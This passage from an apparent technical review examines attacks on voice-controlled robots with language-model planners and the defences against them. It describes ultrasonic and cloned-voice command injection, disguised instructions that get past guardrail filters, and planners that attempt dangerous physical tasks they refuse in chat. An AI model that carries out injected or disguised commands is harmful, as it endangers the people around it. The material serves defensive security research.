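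Movement can also improve the recording. *Lend me an Ear* (2026) describes a robot arm with microphones on its joints that turns to face the person speaking. In recordings mixed with drills, engines and other industrial noise, this gave cleaner speech on average than the fixed microphones it was compared with. A robot that turns towards any voice would presumably turn towards a hidden loudspeaker as well. The improvement was measured for ordinary speech, and it is unknown whether movement helps or hinders attackers overall.

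### Wake words and continuous listening

A wake word adds a step for an attacker. Some robots have one, including Astro and Vector, a palm-sized companion robot that responds to "Hey Vector". Others listen continuously so that people can talk to them naturally, which removes this step but creates the problem of deciding which speech is meant for the robot.

Software agents are bad at deciding when not to act on speech. Latif and colleagues cite a test in which an audio model chose the right tool in 96% to 97% of ordinary cases, but stayed silent in only 1% of cases when the same command came from a different speaker. In their own tests on recorded audio, agents acted on 41% of speech meant for someone else. Adding an explicit check before each action lowered this to between 7% and 10%, and the agents still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming that asking the user resolved any doubt.

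These results were measured on software agents, so similar behavior in robots is an inference. Continuous listening should make attacks easier, partly because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.20 chance of success and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. Repetition would help most against random obstacles such as noise, since a filter that blocks a sentence once will probably block it again.

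### Garbled commands that still work

A language-model planner can often interpret a garbled order that a robot with a fixed list of commands would not act on. Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *From Woofs to Words*, using a dialogue system for a robotic guide dog. They simulated 77 requests and altered each character of the user's text with a probability of 0.3. At that rate, a five-letter word has about a 17% chance of staying intact. Their system's accuracy fell by only 5.2%, while a keyword-based system's accuracy collapsed.

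The experiment used damaged text, a simulated user and no attacker. But an attacker's damaged commands might benefit from the same tolerance, and the five-step chain leaves this out by treating a wrong transcript as a failure. Suppose that motor noise has lowered the transcript figure to 0.45 and that the planner can repair half of the failures. If the later figures stay the same, repair adds

0.8 × 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.97 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

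to the 0.20, for a total of about 0.32. A good planner could therefore undo much of the protection that a noisy robot seems to have.

Repair can also work against the attacker if it uses more than the text. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SIFToM*, built a system that considers what the person has been doing. It first transcribes the speech and has a language model turn the transcript into a goal for the robot. If the model assigns that goal a high enough probability, the robot pursues it. If not, the system weighs each possible goal g against both the person's actions a and the transcript T:

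P(g | a, T) ∝ P(a | g) · P(T | g)

In a demonstration, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal, but the recogniser transcribed the request as "Can you pass the CD box?" The robot still fetched the cereal because there was no CD in sight, cereal fitted the person's actions, and "CD box" sounds like "cereal box".

The team also collected 280 spoken instructions from five people and added noise, accents and mispronunciations. The system identified the right goal in 74% of trials, compared with 64% for Whisper followed by a language model, and 80% for people. On 36 videos of someone preparing breakfast, the figures were 83%, 50% and 100%. About 70% of the system's wrong guesses in the simulation were still useful for the shared task, compared with fewer than 40% for the other systems.

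If an attacker's command arrived garbled while the owner was making breakfast, this method would tend to interpret it as a request for help with breakfast. But the system considers the owner's actions only when the transcript is unclear, so the robot would carry out a clearly transcribed ultrasonic command without checking it against what the owner was doing. The method also needs a complete list of possible goals in advance, which a general household robot won't have.

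Repair could therefore help or hinder an attack, and its effect on real attacks is unknown. It is also unreliable for ordinary speech. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (2024) warns that a language model can introduce new errors when correcting a transcript, and proposes using the recogniser's confidence scores to limit this. A language model can also miss a wrong word. In the Haru study, *Ain't Misbehavin'*, the recogniser transcribed "joking" as "choking", and the paper classifies the language model's reply as an ethical violation.

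### What a camera can contradict

A robot's camera can provide evidence that most smart speakers lack. In Steinberg and Gal's experiments, for example, images contradicted false reports of a spill. An order is harder to contradict than a report, because an order such as "open the left gripper" makes no factual claim. An image can show that the gripper is holding a glass, but the planner must still infer that opening the gripper would drop it.

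Adding a camera image can make a safety check worse. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on harmful written instructions to a simulated household robot. The instructions were disguised in various ways to get past refusals. Llama Guard 3 Vision let through 40% of them when it checked only the text and 54% when it also received the robot's camera image. For EMBGuard, the rate rose from 33% to 64%. The team suggests that the image dilutes the danger signal in the text.

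These pass rates are far below the invented figure of 0.97 in the chain because the instructions were harmful, while the 0.97 is for an order that looks harmless.

A camera is also not completely independent evidence. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes attacks that corrupt a camera's images by projecting light patterns at it. An attacker who controls only sound can't do this, so a camera should still help against that attacker if the planner uses it well. The two filters show that a planner may not use it well.

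### The planner as the last line of defence

If a dangerous command gets through everything else, the planner may still refuse it. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably language models refuse when they control a robot. They gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five dangerous tasks. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air. They varied how the model took part while keeping the tasks and objects the same.

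| What the model did | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Answered a written request for instructions | 73% |
| Wrote a plan after being told that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote program code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moved a simulated robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Did the same with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Set the angles of a simulated robot's joints, using camera images | 19% |

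Naming the objects made almost no difference, so missing information doesn't explain the drop. The drop also appeared on a real two-armed robot, where six models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they controlled the grippers, and three models refused in 41% of 252 trials in which they controlled the joints. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but didn't refuse in any of its trials on the real robot.

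The models failed for different reasons. Some mistook the doll for a bag, while others read the labels on bleach and ammonia and still tried to mix them. Models went ahead with the burner task in 174 real runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models raised these hazards in writing. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started the task, so a planner that accepts an order will seldom refuse it later.

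Torres-Fonseca, in *SafetyALFRED*, reports a similar gap in simulated kitchens, where eleven models identified hazards in questions better than they dealt with them in a plan. Longer tasks may widen this gap. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports that adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks lowered the safety score by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models.

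Refusal rates of 18% to 25% mean the planner went ahead, or tried to, in 75% to 82% of trials, close to the invented 0.8. The match is only rough support because Sun and colleagues used one wording per task, few trials per combination, and written instructions rather than speech. All five tasks were also hazardous. A planner would probably accept an order like "open the left gripper" much more often, so 0.8 may be too low for that kind of attack.

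### Physical results

A robot can accept an order and still fail to carry it out. In their survey of attacks on robots, Liu and colleagues explain that the object may be out of reach, the robot may lack the necessary skill, or its collision limits may stop the movement. They therefore warn that counting every order the model doesn't refuse as a successful attack overstates the danger.

The guardrail simulations measure planning and action together. Wang and colleagues, using the older GPT-4o as the planner, got the harmful result in 48% of attempts with no filter. The corresponding invented figure is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The action step makes robots harder to control than smart speakers, since a speaker that accepts an order to unlock a door has a much simpler action to complete. But an attacker who only wants to cause damage may not need the action to succeed, because a clumsy attempt to move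 a glass can break it.

Because robots can cause physical harm, a low attack success rate would not by itself be reassuring. If a robot is half as likely as a smart speaker to carry out an attacker's order, but the result is ten times as bad, the expected harm is five times as high. *CATWAY* (2026) proposes a check before every skill call that accounts for some errors being worse than others. However, the check relies on the language model's confidence, which an intruder's clear command may not lower.

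A robot takes time to move, which may give someone nearby a chance to stop it, whereas a smart speaker can send an unlock command almost at once. Designs that make robots more responsive shorten that time. *EarlyCommit* (2026) describes a method, tested only on text, for choosing an object while the person is still speaking. The robot commits once its confidence passes a threshold τ, and 1 − τ is the accepted chance of picking the wrong object. With τ at 0.95, it would reach for the wrong object about once in 20 commands, possibly before a filter can check the whole sentence.

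## Tests of filters on the audio, the transcript and both

A stricter filter blocks more of an attacker's commands but also more of the commands the owner meant to give, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The detection rate also depends on whether the attacker knew about the filter and could adjust the attack to it.

| Defence | What it examines | Attacks it stopped | False alarms | Did the attacker know of it? |
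|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: classifier for ultrasonic commands | The recording | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 genuine recordings | No |
| Liu and colleagues: inaudible jamming signal | Nothing; it disrupts ultrasonic commands inside the microphone | More than 98% | No effect on normal commands | No |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues: detector of altered recordings | The internal calculations of an audio-native model | 69% | 1 in 10 alarms | Yes |
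| Wang and colleagues: Llama Guard 3 Vision, without images | The written instruction | 60% | 2.7% of safe instructions | No |
| Dorzhiev: two-stage text filter | The written instruction | 14 of 19 disguises | 0 of 20 harmless commands | Yes |

None of these tests used a physical robot, and only the first three involved sound.

### Detecting and jamming ultrasonic commands

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues built a classifier to recognise the distortion that a microphone adds when it turns ultrasound into speech. In their recordings, the distortion was visible between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They had speech software say "Hey Siri" in 12 voices and recorded each voice twice, once as ordinary sound and once through ultrasound. They trained the classifier on 10 of the 24 recordings, and it sorted the other 14 correctly.

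This result is good evidence that the trace exists, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of how often a detector would miss it. A classifier that missed 30% of attacks would still have about an 8% chance of catching all seven. The test also used a single phrase, and nobody tried to hide the trace.

The system also needs a sensible way to respond when a detector raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues, who built the attack that works through a table, object that a warning may come after the device has carried out the command. Switching off the microphone would stop the attack, but the robot would also miss commands from its owner, who might be telling it to stop.

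Their own defence leaves the microphone on and jams the attack. The phone's loudspeaker continuously plays a weak signal δ at 18 kHz. If an ultrasonic command m arrives on a carrier of frequency f, the microphone squares the sum of the two sounds, which produces an extra term:

a₂(1 + m)δ · cos(2π(f − 18 kHz)t)

For an attack at 22 kHz, this disturbance falls around 4 kHz, among the speech frequencies, and garbles the command. When there is no attack, the jamming signal has no strong ultrasound to mix with, so it stays near 18 kHz and hardly affects normal speech. Liu and colleagues computed δ much as an attacker computes adversarial audio, by looking for a signal that would make a recogniser get more than 70% of the characters wrong, regardless of when the attack began or what frequency it used.

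From 50 cm away, the defence blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of three attacks, including *DolphinAttack* and the researchers' own. The researchers also played normal wake commands 100 times during the attacks, and the assistants responded as usual. However, they did not test an attacker who knew about the jamming and searched for a command that would survive it.

Jamming would be harder to fit to a robot than to a phone, whose loudspeaker is close to its microphone. A robot with microphones around its body might need several loudspeakers, and children in the home might hear them, since some can hear 18 kHz. Jamming also would not stop attacks that use a laser, adversarial audio or ordinary speech, because these have no ultrasonic carrier for it to mix with.

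Another option is to block ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier. *MetaGuardian* (2025) proposes protecting voice assistants with acoustic metamaterials, structures shaped to control how sound passes through them. It notes that modifying commercial microphones and adding external filters are both difficult in practice.

Microphone arrays may suit robots better than they suit phones. Liu and colleagues count the need for several microphones as a drawback, but social robots typically have four. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025), a paper on smart speakers first presented in 2022, notes, however, that one array method, EarArray, detects ultrasound but was not meant to detect fake speech at normal voice frequencies. A robot that relied on EarArray alone would accept a recording of its owner played through an ordinary loudspeaker.

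### Comparing several transcripts of one recording

Adversarial audio often depends on fine details of the recogniser's calculations. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that exploits this by running the same recogniser three times with different rounding of its internal numbers. Genuine speech should produce nearly the same transcript each time, while adversarial audio computed for one kind of rounding may fail under the others.

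Let d₁₂ be the word error rate between the first and second transcripts, and so on. The score is the average over the three pairs:

D = (d₁₂ + d₁₃ + d₂₃) / 3

Suppose an attacker hides "open the left gripper" in a recording of someone saying "play the next song". If the transcript from one kind of rounding contains the hidden command and the other two contain the real words, two of the three pairs of transcripts differ in three of their four words, so D is (75% + 75% + 0%)/3 = 50%. If the owner clearly says "open the left gripper", all three transcripts should match and D should be zero. The detector flags any recording whose D is far from the usual range for genuine speech.

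This method requires no retraining and often reduces accuracy only slightly. Whisper's word error rate on clean recordings stayed between 2.03% and 2.05% under every combination of rounding that the team tried. But the word error rate of one recogniser with an older design rose from 2.9% to 5.8% when the rounding differed from that used in training, and the share of sentences with at least one mistake rose from 32% to 59%. A manufacturer would therefore have to test the method on its own recogniser.

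An attacker who knows about the defence can compute a sound that works under all three kinds of rounding at once. To make this harder, Pizarro and colleagues combined the score with a measure of how uncertain the recogniser was about each part of its output. They report that attackers then had to add much larger noise to avoid detection, which anyone in the room could clearly hear.

Older detectors also compare transcripts. One adds random noise until the transcript changes, which requires transcribing the audio many times. Another transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Pizarro and colleagues note that this second method needs a minimum length of audio, so it would work poorly on a short command to a robot.

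These comparisons are unlikely to catch an ultrasonic command or one spoken by a stranger, because clear speech gives the same transcript each time. But they might flag genuine speech that is hard to recognise. If a manufacturer set the threshold using fluent readers, people with speech impairments would probably face the most false alarms.

### Detectors inside audio-native models

A detector can also monitor the internal calculations of an audio-native model. Chen, Wang and colleagues built one that looks for the shift in attention that their altered recordings cause. They then tested it against an attacker who knew about it and reduced the shift to avoid detection. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points, and the detector missed 31% of attacks.

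In that test, 90% of the detector's alarms were correct, but the share would be much lower in a home, where attacks are rare. If half of the test recordings were attacks, the detector must have wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a robot that received 200 harmless recordings a day would raise about 15 false alarms.

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken requests that get a model to give harmful answers. It found that the model's middle layers often contained clear evidence that a request was harmful, but the model still did not refuse. The paper's defence measures that evidence and, when it is strong, activates extra components that make the model refuse. Across six models and three sets of attacks, the defence lowered the share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

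This defence could help an audio-native robot refuse an openly dangerous order without a separate transcript. But it responds to harmful intent, so it would have the same main weakness as a transcript filter.

### Checking the voice and the speaker

Speaker verification is much less reliable against a prepared attacker than against a stranger who speaks normally. Walker et al. and Liu et al. both got past it with cloned voices.

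Cloning works well partly because it can use the same tools as verification. Liu and colleagues used a network developed for speaker recognition to turn the owner's voice into 256 numbers. A speech generator then produced new sentences to match those numbers. Verification systems commonly compare such numbers, so a close match may pass.

*Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* describes several methods of liveness detection. Some detect the small bursts of breath that reach a microphone when a person speaks, which would probably be too weak to pick up across a room. Others use wireless signals, or use sonar to find the speaker's direction. A system can also check whether the sound matches video of the person talking. Liu and colleagues warn that one such system needs high-precision sensors, but many robots already have at least a camera.

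An attacker who replays recorded speech can correct the recording in advance for the changes a loudspeaker will make. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* includes such an attack in its tests. A liveness check that relies only on the usual frequency differences between loudspeakers and people would defend poorly against it.

Speaker verification and liveness detection catch different attacks. Liveness detection may catch a cloned voice that passes speaker verification, because the sound comes from a loudspeaker. A visitor speaking in the room passes as live but fails speaker verification. Using both checks is sensible for a command such as unlocking the front door, but would be excessive for turning on a lamp, since either check may reject an owner who has a cold or is speaking from the next room.

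### Filters on written instructions

Tests of text filters for robots have used typed text, so their results exclude speech recognition errors. The broadest comparison is Wang and colleagues' benchmark of robot guardrails, published in October 2026. They gave a simulated household robot 300 harmful tasks, disguised in five ways, and 300 safe ones. The table shows how often five arrangements intervened.

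| Check | When it acts | Harmful tasks stopped | Safe tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Before planning | 60% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | On the finished plan | 56% | 22% |
| EMBGuard | On the finished plan | 62% | 31% |
| AgentSpec | Before each action | 20% | 3% |
| RoboSafe | Before each action | 93% | 91% |

RoboSafe had the highest detection rate in the benchmark, but it stopped safe tasks nearly as often as harmful ones, so its alarms were almost meaningless. The robot completed only 11% of the safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a filter. Llama Guard let through far more harmful instructions, but its alarms before planning were strong evidence of a problem.

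Only the first row is strictly a transcript filter, because the other checks run after the planner has produced output. MADRA, another system in the benchmark, also acts before planning, by having several language models debate the instruction. It let through 22% of the harmful instructions. The debate took an average of 9.7 seconds per task, compared with at most 0.6 seconds for Llama Guard.

The attacker's wording made a large difference. Llama Guard's text-only check before planning let through 67% of instructions that described a harmful act in harmless-sounding terms, but only 15% of those produced by an automated attack called RoboPAIR. The researchers used disguises developed to fool planners, not filters, so an attacker who could test different wordings on a copy of Llama Guard would probably get more instructions past it.

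In the benchmark, adding camera images made Llama Guard miss more harmful plans but also lowered the share of safe plans it stopped from 22% to 12%. The images may therefore have made the filter more lenient without greatly reducing its ability to tell safe plans from harmful ones. A manufacturer might recover some of the lost detection by lowering the threshold for an alarm.

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev tested an attacker who knew the filter's rules. The first stage of the filter searches each message for suspicious words and patterns and blocks any message that names both of the robot's destinations. It passes other suspicious messages to a language model, which classifies them as safe or malicious. The filter stopped every known attack and blocked none of 20 harmless commands.

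Blocking none of the 20 harmless commands is only weak evidence that the filter has a low false-alarm rate. All 20 named a single destination, so the rule against naming two destinations could not block any of them. Even among single-destination commands, a filter that wrongly blocks 10% would have about a 12% chance of blocking none of 20.

Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised commands 30 times each. In 58 of the 570 attempts (10.2%), the command got past the filter and sent the robot to the wrong place. Two disguises accounted for all 58 successes. One worked in all 30 attempts and the other in 28, so an attacker who found either of them would succeed almost every time. Three more disguises got past the filter, but the planner did not follow them.

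The two successful commands never reached the language model in the second stage because the first stage had passed them as clean. One used synonyms missing from the list of suspicious words, a method that would work just as well in speech. The other relied on unusual spelling, which a speaker would find hard to convey and a recogniser might correct.

A stranger might not need to disguise a command, because the harmless commands that the filter let through just told the robot to go somewhere.

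### How much two filters catch together

Suppose an audio filter misses 20% of injected commands and wrongly blocks 5% of the owner's, while a transcript filter wrongly blocks 3% of harmless commands. These figures are invented, although 3% is close to Llama Guard's rate in the robot benchmark.

Now suppose an attacker injects an order that the owner might well have given. Its transcript looks like the owner's, so the transcript filter blocks 3% of these commands too and misses 97%. If the two filters make errors independently, the share that gets past both is

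0.20 × 0.97 = 0.194, or 19.4%.

A genuine order has to pass both filters, so the share they wrongly block is

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.0785, or 7.85%.

If an owner gives 200 commands a day, the two filters together would block about 16 of them, compared with 10 for the audio filter alone. Adding the transcript filter raises the share of these attacks stopped by just 0.6 percentage points and causes almost six more false alarms a day.

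The transcript filter is much more useful when the text is openly harmful. If it misses 40% of such commands, as Llama Guard did, and the audio filter misses 20% of injected ones, then 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of openly harmful injected commands get past both. The transcript filter also catches harmful orders from the owner, which the audio filter stops only by accident.

| Command | Audio filter alone | Transcript filter alone | Both |
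|---|---|---|---|
| Injected and harmless-looking: missed | 20% | 97% | 19.4% |
| Injected and openly harmful: missed | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Openly harmful, from the owner: missed | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Harmless, from the owner: wrongly blocked | 5% | 3% | 7.85% |

The assumption of independence makes little difference in the first row, because the two filters together must miss between 17% and 20% of harmless-looking commands no matter how their errors overlap. For openly harmful commands, the possible range is 0% to 20%. An attacker who knows about both filters will aim for the top of that range by choosing words that the transcript filter accepts and a sound that the audio filter accepts.

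The simplest way to combine the two filters is to block an order when either one flags it. A system can also apply rules that depend on both results, as *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) does. One component detects voices and sounds in a recording, and another transcribes it and checks the text. A final step then applies the rules, for instance to a child's voice combined with sexual content. A robot could similarly let someone with an unfamiliar voice request music but not unlock the front door.

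Kang and colleagues report that the filter achieved a 15% gain in accuracy over Google's Gemini 3 used as a judge, in nearly half the time. They tested it on several sets of recordings, including their own collection of more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages, for which they kept only harmful clips that standard text moderation had failed to flag. That collection is a good test of what transcripts miss, but results from it would exaggerate how much checking the sound helps with an ordinary mixture of recordings. The tests also used harmful content, not orders to robots.

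The robot would wrongly block fewer of its owner's commands if it ran both filters only on risky actions. If only 20 of the owner's 200 daily commands start something that is hard to undo, it would wrongly block about 1.6 a day instead of 16. The planner or a fixed rule would first have to identify the risky actions correctly, including opening a hand that is holding a glass.

### Asking before acting

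A false alarm is less annoying if it leads to a question instead of a refusal. *CATWAY*, from November 2026, chooses between acting, asking and refusing by comparing their expected costs. Carrying out a clear instruction costs 0, asking about it costs 1 and refusing it costs 4. For an unsafe instruction, the costs are 20, 2 and 0. Let p be the probability that an instruction is clear, and suppose that the only alternative is that it is unsafe. The expected costs are then:

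- act: 20(1 − p)
- ask: p + 2(1 − p)
- refuse: 4p

Acting has the lowest expected loss when p is above 18/19, or about 0.95, and refusing has the lowest when p is below 0.4. In between, the robot should ask. An instruction from an unauthorised person also counts as unsafe, so a doubtful result from speaker verification could lower p and lead the robot to ask.

The full method also covers ambiguous and impossible instructions, and it estimates the probabilities by querying a language model 11 times. In tests with written instructions, using three small models in six configurations, an agent with the method carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. An agent without it carried out only three in 852 decisions, so the method made little difference here, evidently because most of the instructions were easy to recognise as unsafe.

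Because of its caution, the method acted immediately on only 72% of clear instructions in the household test, compared with 92% for a model simply told to choose. At these rates, an owner who gave 200 clear orders a day would face a question or a refusal about 56 times instead of 16. A manufacturer could reduce these interruptions by raising the penalty for asking, but the robot would then act on weaker evidence.

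*Ask, Don't Guess*, from October 2026, describes a system that handles speech recognition errors by asking the speaker to repeat only the doubtful words. After each word, the system estimates whether a clearer recording would change the transcript. The researchers trained it by comparing transcripts from distant microphones with transcripts of the same speech from microphones close to the speaker.

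The system also estimates whether the recogniser has missed words between two others. If the recogniser transcribes the gripper command as "do open the left gripper", the robot could ask what the owner said between "do" and "open". A language model then uses the reply to correct only that part of the transcript.

On recorded meetings, the system removed 16% of word errors when a close microphone supplied the replies, and 23% when speech software did. The cost was about six units of burden per minute, where

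burden = interruptions + 0.05 × words repeated.

That would be intolerable in a meeting but perhaps acceptable for a robot that receives a few short orders an hour. However, the word error rate started at about 30%, so a 16% reduction still leaves it at about 25%. The researchers also simulated all the replies, and real people may rephrase or correct themselves instead of repeating the missing words.

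Asking the owner to confirm a risky action can catch errors that both filters miss. If the recogniser drops "not" from an order, the robot might ask, "Shall I open my left hand and let go of the glass?" The owner will notice the mistake unless the robot asks so often that the owner says yes out of habit. Confirmation also makes an attack with inaudible commands easier to notice, because the robot asks about an order that nobody in the room gave.

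An attacker can inject a spoken "yes" as well as a command, so the answer to a confirmation question needs protection. For serious actions, a button on the robot or a prompt on the owner's phone would be safer than a spoken answer, because an attacker who controls only sound can't press either one.

Xiao and Cossovich's system asks questions less often, only when a request is incomplete or ambiguous. After approval, the software that moves their wheelchair-mounted arm receives a fixed instruction from its training instead of the user's words. Strange wording therefore can't influence the movement directly, although an intruder can still request any delivery the arm can make. The arm completed 16 of 20 test deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps.

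### Why "stop" needs its own path

When a filter blocks an order to move, the robot stays still, which is usually safe. But blocking "stop" is dangerous because the robot keeps moving. Dorzhiev's text filter carries this risk because it blocks a message whenever its second stage produces an error, even if the message is "stop".

With the two filters in the worked example, about one genuine "stop" in 13 would fail. Delay adds to the danger. A slow robot at 0.25 metres per second would travel another 15 cm during a 0.6-second text check and 2.4 metres during a 9.7-second debate. Asking the speaker a question such as "Did you say stop?" would take longer than many text checks.

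Xiao and Cossovich avoid these delays with a separate stop detector, which is always on and needs no wake phrase or network connection. In the 20 tests, all run while the arm was approaching its target, the median time from the end of the stop word to the last movement of a joint was 210 milliseconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel about 5 cm in that time.

Such a detector accepts any voice, so it must not be able to start or resume a movement. Otherwise, an attacker could use it to bypass all the other filters.

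Twenty successes out of 20 are encouraging, but the failure rate could still be several per cent. Xiao and Cossovich give no count of false stops during ordinary conversation. They tested only the word "stop", but a frightened person might shout "no" or "wait", and someone with a speech impairment might say a word the detector doesn't recognise.

Loud motors or ultrasonic noise could prevent any spoken command from working, so a robot also needs a way to stop that does not depend on sound. A large button is the obvious choice for most people, but many users of a wheelchair-mounted arm could not reach or press one in time and would need a switch that suits the movements they can make.
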